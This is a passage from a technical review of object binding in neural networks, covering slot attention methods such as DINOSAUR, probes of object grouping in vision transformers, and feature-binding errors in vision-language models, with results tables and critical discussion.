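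To find the cause, Yang and Yang altered the objects and trained the networks again. Painting each object in its own average colour improved the results a lot for almost every method. Giving the objects in a picture clearly different textures also helped a lot, while filling in the dents in their outlines helped only a little. When they combined these changes and also made the objects similar in size, all the methods did as well as they had on synthetic scenes. The networks had evidently relied on conditions that hold in CLEVR, where each object has one colour that usually differs from its neighbours' colours. A photographed person in a white shirt and dark trousers has more than one colour, and the shirt may look more like a nearby wall than like the trousers.

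### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) attributed the failure to the training task. A network can quickly reduce its error in rebuilding pixels by getting the colours roughly right in each area, so this training does little to make it group a shirt and trousers together. Their network, DINOSAUR, instead rebuilds the image's patch embeddings h, which come from DINO, a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. DINOSAUR groups the image into slots, decodes them into its own version, y, of these embeddings, and learns by reducing ‖y − h‖². Patches on one object tend to have similar DINO embeddings even where their colours differ, so one slot can describe them together.

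The mBO scores below are percentages. The figures for slot attention trained on pixels come from the comparison by Chatzisavvas and colleagues, and the others from Seitzer and colleagues. PASCAL VOC photographs often show a single large object, while COCO photographs show at least two objects and often dozens. For the category scores, all objects of one kind in a picture, such as all its cars, count as a single region.

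| Network | VOC, objects | VOC, categories | COCO, objects | COCO, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on pixels | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| DINOSAUR, each slot decoded separately | 39.5 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| DINOSAUR, all slots decoded together | 44.0 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

Further experiments showed that the new target mattered more than the new encoder. When Seitzer and colleagues kept DINO as the encoder but had the network rebuild pixels, it produced stripes. With a convolutional encoder trained from scratch and DINO's embeddings as the target, the network did about as well as it had with DINO as the encoder. Embeddings from three other self-supervised networks also worked as targets, with mBO scores on COCO within half a point of one another, so the idea does not depend on DINO in particular.

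The choice of decoder affected what the slots represented. The network in the last row of the table uses a transformer decoder that rebuilds the patches one after another, drawing on all the slots. Its category scores are well above its object scores because it tends to put several objects of the same kind into one slot. The simpler decoder, which handles each slot separately, draws looser masks but is better at telling such objects apart. Which network is better at finding objects therefore depends partly on the score. On rendered scenes with realistic objects, the one with the simpler decoder had the higher foreground ARI (66.0 against 55.7) but the lower mBO (35.0 against 42.4).

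### Four weaknesses and attempts to repair them

DINOSAUR uses the same number of slots for every image in a dataset, and its results change markedly with that number. With too few slots, objects have to share, and with too many, the network tends to break them up. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, therefore start with more slots than most images need, 33 for COCO, and select a subset for each image during training. They define the quality of a slot as

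Qⱼ = (slot j's weight on the patches where it has the largest weight) / (slot j's total weight)

A slot that dominates one region and has almost no weight elsewhere scores close to 1. The procedure adds slots in order of quality until they cover most of the image, skipping any that mainly cover patches already covered. The decoder then largely ignores the rest. On new images, all the slots compete, and those that win no patches drop out.

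QASA scored 36.7 in mBO on COCO, compared with 35.0 for SPOT, a refinement of DINOSAUR with a fixed number of slots. Selecting slots by coverage alone gave only 25.3, so most of the improvement came from the quality measure. On the rendered scenes of MOVi-C, QASA scored 46.9, slightly below SPOT's 47.3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of slots works well there because the number of objects varies less. However, the quality measure does not test whether a slot holds an object, since a slot that cleanly covers a patch of sky would also score close to 1.

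Even with a suitable number of slots, two of them may share one object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues look for such pairs by computing the overlap between the weights of two slots:

overlap = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two slots' weights on patch i. If the overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the overlaps seen in training, the procedure replaces the pair with a weighted average and sums their attention weights. It repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds the threshold. Merging slots during DINOSAUR's training raised mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on VOC and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C. Switching off the surplus slots instead of merging them gave no improvement on VOC, so the gain came from combining their contents.

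This method cannot combine slots that cover separate parts of the same object. Two slots that each have half the weight on every patch of a dog have an overlap of one third. But if one slot has the dog's head and the other its body, with no patches in common, their overlap is zero and the procedure leaves the dog in two pieces.

The opposite error is one slot containing two objects. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) show a photograph where slots computed from DINO's tenth layer grouped a dog with a person, while slots from later layers separated them but included some background. They run slot attention on several layers, match the slots whose masks overlap most, and combine each matched set. In DINOSAUR, this produced more accurate masks than any single layer.

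A third weakness is that the initial slots are random, so a different draw can lead to a different division of the same image. The network could instead learn a separate starting point for each slot. Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSA*, cite Jia, Liu and Huang's *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) as an example. But Locatello and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed set of learned starting points cannot add slots for scenes with more objects.

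A more recent method, DIAS, clusters similar slots and then re-initializes them. In a comparison on COCO that Madan and colleagues compiled, it had an mBO of 31.7, compared with 28.7 for DINOSAUR. DIAS also trains the network on its own output, so re-initialization may account for only part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the division of one image varies between draws, so it doesn't directly test whether the method reduces dependence on the starting point.

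The last weakness is that slots form a flat list, with nothing to record that a wheel belongs to a car or a car to a row of traffic. Madan and colleagues run three sets of slots on the same DINOv2 embeddings. On COCO, 2 slots separate foreground from background, 6 separate categories, and 11 separate individual objects. An additional training term encourages each finer slot to resemble one of the coarser slots. The network also learns from human-drawn masks for 10% of the training images. The table gives ARI scores on COCO, with SPOT trained separately for each level:

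| Level | SPOT, no masks | SPOT, 10% masks | HSA, no masks | HSA, 10% masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground and background | 27.5 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 69.0 |
| Categories | 40.6 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Individual objects | 36.7 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 47.1 |

The column for HSA without masks comes from a separate set of runs, which also left out the term linking the levels. Without masks, HSA did slightly worse than SPOT on categories and individual objects, so its advantage there depends on the human examples. The term linking the levels changed the scores by less than one point. HSA's finer slots nested inside its coarser ones about as well as those of three separate SPOT models did. The share of an individual-object slot's weight that fell inside its best-matching category slot was 86.4% for HSA and 86.3% for SPOT.

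These levels also stop at whole objects, leaving out the parts that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to capture. Madan and colleagues show pictures in which HSA separates ski poles from a skier, but COCO's outlines do not mark that division, so the split lowers the ARI score.

### Objects or regions of similar features

Slot attention groups inputs that match the same slot, without any definition of an object. The training task favours groups that one short description can cover. Each resulting group is a region of similar features, which coincides with an object if the object's parts resemble one another more than they resemble their surroundings.

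Slot attention can group similar features without relying on colour. Locatello and colleagues trained it on a greyscale version of CLEVR, and it still reached an ARI of 98.5. Shading and position were apparently enough. On white shapes against a black background, it scored only 69.4. Where two white shapes overlap, there is no visible boundary between them, so a viewer has to infer from the combined outline that there are two shapes. This inference is closer to the Gestalt cues of continuity and closure than to similarity.

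Slots do not automatically find compact regions either. The inputs encode position, so a network can learn to group neighbouring patches, but the formulas do not require a slot's region to be connected. They include nothing like Spelke's principle of cohesion, by which an unbroken surface links all the points of one object. *Spotlight Attention* (2023) describes an added preference for regions that lie close together. This preference improved results on several synthetic datasets, most of all on ClevrTex, a version of CLEVR with varied textures, and allowed 7 slots to match the performance of 11. The original method therefore did not make full use of compactness. But compactness alone is not enough. On MOVi scenes, Seitzer and colleagues found that slot attention trained on pixels did about as well as cutting each image into regular blocks, which are compact but ignore the objects.

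Two parked cars of the same model and colour are harder to separate because their patches differ mainly in position. DINOSAUR has enough slots to represent each car separately, but with the transformer decoder, one slot would probably cover both cars and represent their category. Networks that apply slots to video can also use motion, which separates the cars once one drives away.

DINOSAUR's success is also partly due to DINO, whose embeddings already group many of the patches that belong together. Seitzer and colleagues applied k-means clustering to these embeddings, with no slots or further training. On the MOVi scenes, the resulting masks were better than those from slot attention trained on pixels.

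## Object grouping that vision transformers learn without slots

DINO has no slots and learned to group patches without being trained on object outlines. Researchers have therefore asked how much grouping an ordinary vision transformer learns by itself, and whether that grouping separates individual objects or only kinds of objects.

### Why transformers might be unable to bind

Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that existing neural networks could not bind information flexibly. The routes information takes through a network depend largely on its architecture and weights, which are fixed after training. But any feature can appear on any object, so those routes would have to change from one image to the next. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) collects two further objections from cognitive science. Vision transformers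 lack feedback loops that could refine a first guess about which parts belong together. They also lack symbols, so they seem to have no way to refer to "this car" as a program refers to something with a variable.

Slot attention addresses the first objection by making slots compete for each image's contents. Li and colleagues think ordinary attention may be enough. A transformer computes new attention weights for every image, so information can take different routes through fixed connections. Representing which patches belong together should also help a network with its training tasks, so it could learn to do this even though the ability is not built in.

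### A probe for pairs of patches

A patch is the smallest unit a vision transformer handles, so any grouping has to appear as a relation between patches. Li and colleagues call this relation IsSameObject. They trained probes to predict it from the embeddings of two patches, using ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They describe the result as binding, though it is only part of binding. Huang and colleagues point out that a network may encode which patches belong together without encoding which features do.

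The main probes were:

- Linear: σ(Wx + Wy + b)
- Quadratic: σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)
- Class-based: Σ_c p(c)q(c)

Here W, W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, giving values above one half for positive numbers.

The linear probe scores each patch and adds the two scores, so it cannot solve the task, whatever the embeddings contain. Suppose patches 1 and 2 lie on one car and patches 3 and 4 on another, and let s(i, j) be the total inside σ for patches i and j. Then s(1, 2) + s(3, 4) equals s(1, 3) + s(2, 4), because both sides sum the same four patch scores. The probe therefore cannot make both same-car pairs positive and both mixed pairs negative. It would have done worse than the quadratic probe on any network, but Li and colleagues take the quadratic probe's large lead as a sign that the network stores IsSameObject in quadratic form.

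The quadratic probe uses matrices W₁ and W₂ to convert two embeddings, x and y, into shorter lists of numbers, then takes the dot product of the lists, much as attention compares a query with a key. A restricted version replaces W₁ᵀW₂ with a diagonal matrix, so each number in x is multiplied only by the number at the same position in y. The full version did better, which suggests that the information is spread across combinations of positions rather than stored in a few dedicated ones.

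The class-based probe estimates how likely each of the two patches is to belong to each class, such as car or tree. Its score is the probability that both patches belong to the same class, so it would count two cars parked side by side as one object. A variant used object identities in place of classes. The quadratic probe beat both from the middle layers onwards. Li and colleagues conclude that the embeddings distinguish individual objects as well as classes.

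Supporting that conclusion requires test pairs for which class gives the wrong answer, and there were few. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, reconstructed the procedure and found that only 1.0% of the pairs joined two objects of the same class. A probe that identified every patch's class perfectly but could not tell individual objects apart would therefore be wrong on only about 1% of pairs. The quadratic probe made far more errors, so it may have beaten the class-based probe simply by extracting class information more effectively.

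### The effect of the training objective

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always guessing "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A single threshold on the distance between the two embeddings raises this to 77.2%. With the quadratic probe, DINOv2-Large reached 90.2%. A transformer trained on labelled photographs reached 84.2%, CLIP, which is trained to match photographs with captions, reached 82.9%, and a masked autoencoder reached 76.3%. The other three sizes of DINOv2 scored between 86.7% and 88.8%, so size mattered less than the type of training.

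Li and colleagues suggest a reason for each of the higher scores. DINO trains a network to give consistent outputs for different views of the same photograph, which favors features that stay with an object across views. With labels such as "dog", a network learns about the main object in an image. A caption such as "the red car" may give all the patches of the car a common target. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the training objective, because the networks' training data also differed. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, for example, while masked autoencoders typically learn from the much smaller ImageNet.

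The masked autoencoder's low score also depends on the test. Tartaglini and Lepori trained the same type of quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs placed close together. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, 72 students judged whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object, and a small network made the same judgement from the embeddings at the two dots. Sabri and colleagues used attention weights to tell apart objects of the same category. The table compares all four tests. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-object pair.

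| Network | Li: pairs in ADE20K (%) | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs (%) | Two dots on a photograph (%) | Sabri: same category (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 89.0 | 0.795 |
| Trained on labels | 84.2 | 95.5 | 70.6–72.2 | 0.648 |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3 | 99.0 | 80.7 | 0.812 |
| Without any information | 72.6 | 50.1 | 50 | 0.5 |

The ranking of training objectives for grouping changes from test to test. The masked autoencoder comes last in the first test, but it beats the label-trained networks in the other three and narrowly beats DINOv2 in two of those. Its weak result on ADE20K could reflect how much that test depends on knowledge of classes, since filling in missing patches doesn't require a network to name anything. On the test of overall layout described earlier, Li, Wen and colleagues found that DINOv2 did significantly worse than networks trained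 as masked autoencoders or with CLIP's method.

An experiment that changed the training gives firmer evidence than these comparisons. The two-dot study took four networks that had learned from labels and trained their last block further on the same kind of labels, while pushing the similarities between each network's patches towards those in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Accuracy on the two-dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and image classification accuracy was the same as in networks given the same extra training without this push.

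They also tried copying only DINOv3's summary embedding, which describes the whole image, but this did not improve the prediction of people's response times. Copying the similarities between patches raised the two transformers' scores from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 is the limit set by disagreement among people. Grouping therefore depends on what a network learns in training about relations between patches, and a network can acquire it late. Because DINOv3 had already learned the pattern, the experiment does not show which part of DINO's own training produced it.

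### Shuffling the binding signal

To test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, Li and colleagues multiplied each patch's embedding by the matrix from their trained probe and treated the result as its binding component. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe worked best, they shuffled these components among the patches of an image and left the rest of each embedding unchanged. They then retrained simple classifiers to divide each image by category and by individual object, and measured the network's loss on its original training task.

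| Measure | Intact | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true regions, by category (%) | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 |
| Overlap with true regions, by individual object (%) | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 |
| Training loss (lower is better) | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Full shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for categories by about a ninth. The opposite experiment used the true outlines to give all patches on an object the same average binding component. This raised the score for individual objects from 35.14 to 37.02 but slightly lowered the score for categories, to 43.59.

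These effects show that the altered part of the embedding matters, but they are weaker evidence that it matters because it marks objects. The probe's matrix captures whatever helps predict IsSameObject, including class, and the drop in the category score suggests that shuffling damaged class information too. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the embeddings would show how much of the damage comes from disruption in general, but Li and colleagues do not report such a control. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

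Li and colleagues' other evidence that the model uses this signal is a correlation between the probe's scores at one layer and the attention weights at the next. In two middle layers, on an image with two identical cars and a boat, the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the probe's scores accounted for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues expected modest correlations because attention serves many purposes, but these results only weakly support their statement that the signal actively guides attention.

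### How the signal fades with distance

A single accuracy figure also hides which pairs the probe gets right. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained the same kind of probe and looked only at pairs of patches on the same object. The probability that the probe joined them fell as the distance d between them grew, following the curve

P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

The constant c is the floor at which the curve levels off, a is the height of the curve above that floor at zero distance, and λ sets how quickly it falls. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The measured probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs. If those patches are about 1.5 patches apart on average, then

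a ≈ (0.69 − 0.43) / exp(−1.5/5.5) ≈ 0.34

The curve then gives 0.56 at a distance of 5.5 patches, 0.48 at 11 and 0.45 at 16.5. Singal measured 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The part of the signal that depends on distance halves about every 3.8 patches.

The distance between patches explains most of the effect of object size. On ADE20K, the probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs on objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects that covered 64 or more. Large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. At any given distance, objects of different sizes gave similar results, and pairs less than three patches apart scored 0.74 in every size group.

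CLIP showed a similar decline on COCO, with λ at about 7.6 and c at 0.42. The masked autoencoder's probe was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.54, so there was no signal that could decline. Li and colleagues also found a low score with a closely related probe. The decline appeared with three types of probe, so Singal regards it as a property of the networks' representations.

The decline may have another explanation, because all three types of probe learned from pairs that Singal had not matched for distance. In ordinary photographs, nearby patches are more likely to lie on the same object. Embeddings contain position information, so any of these probes could have learned to rate distant pairs as less likely to share an object. The decline would then partly reflect the probe's use of distance, and the network might still link distant parts of an object. Singal says that some decline is close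 to expected, since nearby patches have similar features anyway, and gives more weight to the floor.

The floor of 0.43 is evidence of a link between distant patches only if pairs on different objects score lower at the same distance. The probe learned from equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so without any information it would settle at about 0.5.

Singal interprets the floor as a trace of object class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance left a gap of 12.6 points, and matching them for size left 13.1. A rule based only on the similarity of the embeddings had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The trained probe's larger gap shows that training it to separate objects made it rely more on class. On COCO, the gap reached 27.8 points for objects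 smaller than 24 patches.

People also find it harder to group distant parts of an object, but the distance mainly slows them down. In the two-dot experiment, they answered correctly on 92% of same-object trials when the dots were close and on 90% when the dots were about twice as far apart.

Singal's results on parts depend on the probe's training labels. The probe joined a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, to a patch on the whole mug as often as it joined two patches within the whole. But it had learned from outlines of whole objects, which count the handle as part of the mug, so the result shows that the probe learned to divide scenes the way its labels do. The embeddings may still distinguish handles from mugs, and a probe trained on parts could test that.

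Singal found that occlusion had little effect on how well the models grouped an object's patches. Among ADE20K objects of the same size, partly hidden ones scored 0.3 points higher than fully visible ones in DINOv3 and 1.3 points lower in DINOv2. Before matching for size, hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher, because those in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. Huang and colleagues found that occlusion did affect the binding of features. As they lowered the camera in CLEVR scenes, so that objects overlapped more, the share of binding information that their probe recovered from DINOv2 fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues probed summaries of the whole image, and a network can group a hidden object's patches even if the summary doesn't preserve which colour belongs to that object.

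### Individuals, classes and closeness

The two studies show that a probe can often predict from a network's embeddings whether two patches belong to the same object, and that its errors vary with the patches' class and distance. A signal that encoded only class and distance would not distinguish individual objects, because it would group the touching bumpers of two parked cars more readily than the front and back of one car.

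Position is a legitimate cue for telling objects apart. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches look the same and carry the same position information, attention must give them identical outputs. A network can therefore distinguish two identical cars only by using position. But it must also use position to work out which patches belong to the same car, and nearness alone is not enough to determine that.

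Li and colleagues tested their probe on an image with two identical red cars, a third car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In middle layers, it separated the individual cars, and towards the top of the network it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Each patch's position also became harder to decode there. This is direct evidence that the middle layers distinguish individual objects, but it comes from one composed scene.

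Tartaglini and Lepori's blob images provide a larger test without class as a cue, since both blobs in an image are identical. Scrambling or rotating the patches within each blob's area broke up the outline and lowered the probe's score on DINOv2 from 98.7% to 87.2%. The unbroken outline therefore helped the probe, but the probe could do much of the task using other cues, probably including closeness.

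Sabri and colleagues controlled for both class and closeness in photographs. Both patches in every pair they tested lay on objects of the same category. For each distance and direction between patches, they used as many pairs from one individual as from two. For example, if two patches on one zebra were three steps across and one down from each other, a matching pair had the same spacing but lay on two different zebras. Without this matching, closeness alone predicted whether two patches belonged to the same individual with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO.

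Under these conditions, the similarity of two embeddings was a poor guide, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks. The best comparison based on queries, keys or attention weights did better, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.81 depending on the network. In the same heads, the values preserved category better. These heads thus tend to distinguish one zebra from another when selecting where to read, but the content they retrieve mainly encodes that both are zebras.

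This result bears on whether the trained probe found something artificial. An attention head compares patches i and j by computing

qᵢ · kⱼ = hᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K hⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the normalized embeddings that enter the layer. The formula has the same form as the quadratic probe, but the network learned the matrices W_Q and W_K during its own training, without object outlines in most of the cases tested. Li and colleagues had tried a layer's query and key matrices in place of their trained ones and obtained lower accuracy. Sabri and colleagues looked at each head separately and found that a few were much better than the rest. They did use labels to select those heads, on 102 photographs, but the selected heads also worked on other photographs and on COCO.

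*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports object information in queries, keys and values, and across many layers, but its task is finding objects in an image. Sabri and colleagues also found that values did about as well as queries and keys, on average, at telling an object from the background, which is easier than telling two zebras apart.

### Redirecting one attention head

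Patches on the same object need not attend to one another. Sabri and colleagues found that they tend to read from the same region of the image, which can be summarized by an average location:

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼpⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the attention weight from patch i to patch j, pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and μᵢ is called the attention address of patch i. In 215 photographs of people, the addresses in one DINOv2 attention head distinguished pairs of body parts belonging to one person from the same pairs split between two people, with an AUC of 0.935. Similarity of appearance cannot explain this, because a person's head and torso look different.

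Two identical copies of a zebra, pasted into one scene, had separate addresses. When the experimenters moved one copy, its address moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 0.98. The head is in layer 10 of 12, so individual objects can remain separate late in a network, even though Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars there.

To find out what controls the address, the researchers isolated the part of a query that favours some locations over others regardless of what they show, and described it with five numbers. They then changed the query of a patch on person A as little as possible to give it the five numbers from a patch on person B. B's share of the patch's attention minus A's share rose from −0.50 to +0.22, so the patch now read more from B. Random changes of the same size that preserved the five numbers left the difference at −0.49. In seven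 of the eight networks, the same edit reversed which person the selected head attended to more.

This is the clearest causal evidence so far that a transformer uses something like an object's location to direct its processing. However, the edit changed only where one head read for one patch, and the rest of the network still processed that patch as part of A. Two later heads that also distinguish individuals moved slightly towards B but still favoured A, with differences of −0.25 and −0.24.

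Sabri and colleagues also used the same five numbers to divide whole images, clustering DINOv2's patches by them on 1,587 COCO photographs that each contained at least two objects of one category. This gave a foreground ARI of 0.615, compared with 0.289 for clustering the final embeddings and 0.325 for clustering the patches by position alone. SPOT, a slot-based model trained on COCO, scored 0.356. On the full COCO validation set, SPOT's masks were more accurate (mBO 0.349 against 0.300) because the clusters broke up the background and had imprecise edges. DINOv2 thus has information that separates repeated objects better than SPOT's slots do, but turning it into clean outlines takes further processing.

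## Why vision-language models mix up features in crowded scenes

A vision-language model passes an image encoder's patch embeddings to a language model, which writes the answer. Even if the embeddings separate the objects in a picture, the language model has to find the right patches and report the features that belong together. Models often get this wrong when a picture contains many objects, and their errors follow a pattern.

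### Errors that increase with shared features

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) used tasks from research on human vision to test four leading models of the time: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the search task, each picture contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also contained a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models made no errors, however many distractors there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number of objects grew. Treisman and Gelade had found a similar contrast in how long people take to search. Campbell and colleagues measured accuracy instead because response times are hard to interpret in these models.

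A list of the features in the image is enough for the easy search, because the target is present if green appears anywhere. The hard search requires binding each color to its shape, because red, green, L and T all appear whether or not the target is present.

In the counting task, the models described each object in a picture and then gave the total. They were usually right with up to five objects, but accuracy dropped sharply from six onward. This is close to the limit of four to six objects that people can take in at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when the objects were identical.

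The third task was to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The score was the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. Campbell and colleagues measured how much the objects shared features by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. If a model mixes up which features go together, it may report a yellow X.

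Every triplet has a middle object, here the green triangle, which shares its colour with one of the others and its shape with the other. If no two objects in a scene are identical, the number of triplets is therefore

T = Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of other objects with the same colour as object i, and sᵢ is the number with the same shape. Adding a fourth object to the three above gives these results:

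| Fourth object | Triplets | False objects the triplets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1 | Yellow X |
| Yellow circle | 2 | Yellow X, green circle |
| Yellow X | 4 | None, because all four combinations are present |

Each row has the same number of objects but different opportunities for confusion. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects. Four text-to-image programs also made more errors when drawing scenes with more triplets.

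The experimenters varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets also had objects that were more alike in general. The results link errors to shared features, but they don't show that triplets matter more than overall similarity. The triplet count is also only a rough guide, since a scene can have many triplets and suggest no new false object, as in the last row of the table. Grid puzzles typically have few colours and many repeated shapes, so a model that receives them as images may have similar trouble.

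### Interference and hurried human vision

Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to interference. A network can represent a red triangle by combining general representations of red and of triangle. This compositional code helps the network generalize, because whatever it learns about red applies to every red object. But when a picture contains several objects, they all use the same small set of representations, and the network can mix up which colour goes with which shape. A conjunctive code, with a separate representation for every combination, would avoid the confusion, but the network could not apply what it learned about red triangles to red squares.

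On this account, mixing up features is a sign that a model has a compositional code. The account also suggests that extra training on crowded scenes could reduce the errors by pushing the model towards separate representations, which generalize less well.

When vision-language models mix up features in crowded scenes, their errors resemble the illusory conjunctions in Treisman and Gelade's theory. People make such errors when they have to respond quickly or their attention is overloaded. Campbell and colleagues compare a model's single pass through a picture to a person's brief glimpse.

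The comparison fits the search results better than the counting results. Swapping colours among ten red circles changes nothing, so a model that miscounts them has not attached a colour to the wrong shape. It has merged some circles, missed some or counted some twice, which is a failure of individuation. The instructions may also have contributed, because the models had to describe every object before counting, and it is easier to tell which objects are already on a list when they differ.

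Another task tested the effect of crowding more directly by separating the objects. The models saw three pairs of objects and had to choose which of the other two pairs matched the relations in the first, such as "same shape, different color". The pairs appeared either together in one image or in three separate images. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at listing all the features and from 91% to 99% at choosing the matching pair. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed the features perfectly in both conditions but chose the right pair only 56% and 60% of the time. It evidently struggled mainly to compare relations, so crowding does not explain every failure on such tasks.

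In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for a compositional code inside the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL. They showed it single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape and measured how similar the embeddings were. A red L should partly resemble a red T and a blue L if the code is compositional, but neither if it is conjunctive. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

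A perfectly compositional code would also produce a second figure this high, so the result is not evidence of an additional conjunctive code. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns a similarity of 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to those that share one feature and 0 to the rest, while the conjunctive pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations and 0 to all others. The correlation between these two patterns across the full 16-by-16 table is 0.63.

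In scenes with 50 objects, the same model gave more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none. Interference would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible search for a green L that starts with the green objects. The attention pattern alone therefore does not show that something has gone wrong.

### Measuring how much binding information survives

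As with the animals drawn in typed characters, wrong answers do not show whether the image encoder or the language model is at fault. The formal account by Huang and colleagues helps to separate the two, because it measures what the encoder's embeddings contain. Part of their measure of binding information, I(O; Z), comes from the features alone. For example, a network that registers no red anywhere can rule out every red object. To remove this part, Huang and colleagues use a second quantity:

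I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The equation holds because the list of objects, O, fully determines the list of features, F, so information about the objects always includes information about the features. The rest is information about how the features are combined.

The test images contained 18 coloured shapes that did not overlap. Each image used six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes, so a viewer who knew only which colours and shapes appeared would still have to work out which 18 of the 36 possible combinations were present. Identifying the objects required 39.9 bits of information, of which knowing the colours and shapes provided 7.0. The table shows how much of this information different probes could recover from DINOv2, in bits and as a share of the maximum.

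| Embeddings and probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary embedding, linear probe | 5.7 (14.3%) | 0.3 (0.8%) |
| Summary embedding, quadratic probe | 17.9 (44.9%) | 12.5 (37.9%) |
| Summary embedding, deep network | 19.4 (48.5%) | 13.9 (42.4%) |
| All patch embeddings, attention probe | 36.8 (92.2%) | 31.0 (94.1%) |

Almost all the information the linear probe recovered was about features. The quadratic probe, which can multiply parts of the embedding together, did nearly as well as the much larger deep network. Huang and colleagues also built a quadratic probe that had to use the same weights for red in every red object and for square in every square one. Its error was only 2.4 bits higher. The summary embedding therefore seems to store combinations largely as products of a colour part and a shape part, which is another sign of a compositional code.

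The amount that survives also depends on the image and the encoder. With CLIP, the recovered share fell as the number of possible colours and shapes grew. On similar images, raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4%.

Vision-language models usually receive the patch embeddings rather than the summary. If those embeddings contain over 90% of the binding information, a likely source of the errors is how the language model uses them. This inference is tentative, because Campbell and colleagues tested commercial models whose encoders may differ from DINOv2. A probe trained to find 64 specific objects also has an easier task than a model that must answer any question about any picture.

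### Position as an index

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studies how a language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, retrieves an object's features as it completes captions. For a picture of a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the caption might begin "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue".

At the last word of the unfinished caption, activations in the middle layers mainly encoded the missing object's position, while those in later layers mainly encoded its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues therefore proposed that the model first works out the object's position and then uses it to look up the features. They call the model's representation of this position a "position ID". It works like a row number in a table, which identifies a row regardless of what the row contains.

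To find the attention heads responsible, researchers ran the model on two pictures and copied a head's output from the second run into the first. Suppose the first picture has a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, and the caption has yet to mention the blue one. The second picture has the same objects with their places swapped, so the same caption should still continue with "blue", but the blue object is now on the left. If the copied output carries a position, the model will use the left side of the first picture and continue with "red". If it carries a colour, the answer will remain "blue".

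Another pair of pictures tests for the opposite. Here the second picture has a green star where the first has the blue circle. A head that carries features should now change the answer to "green", while a head that carries a position should have no effect, because the position is the same. For both tests, the effect of copying is

s = (ℓ′(a′) − ℓ′(a)) − (ℓ(a′) − ℓ(a))

where a is the original answer, a′ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the model's scores for each word before and after copying. Heads that carried positions were mostly in layers 18 to 21, and heads that retrieved features were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

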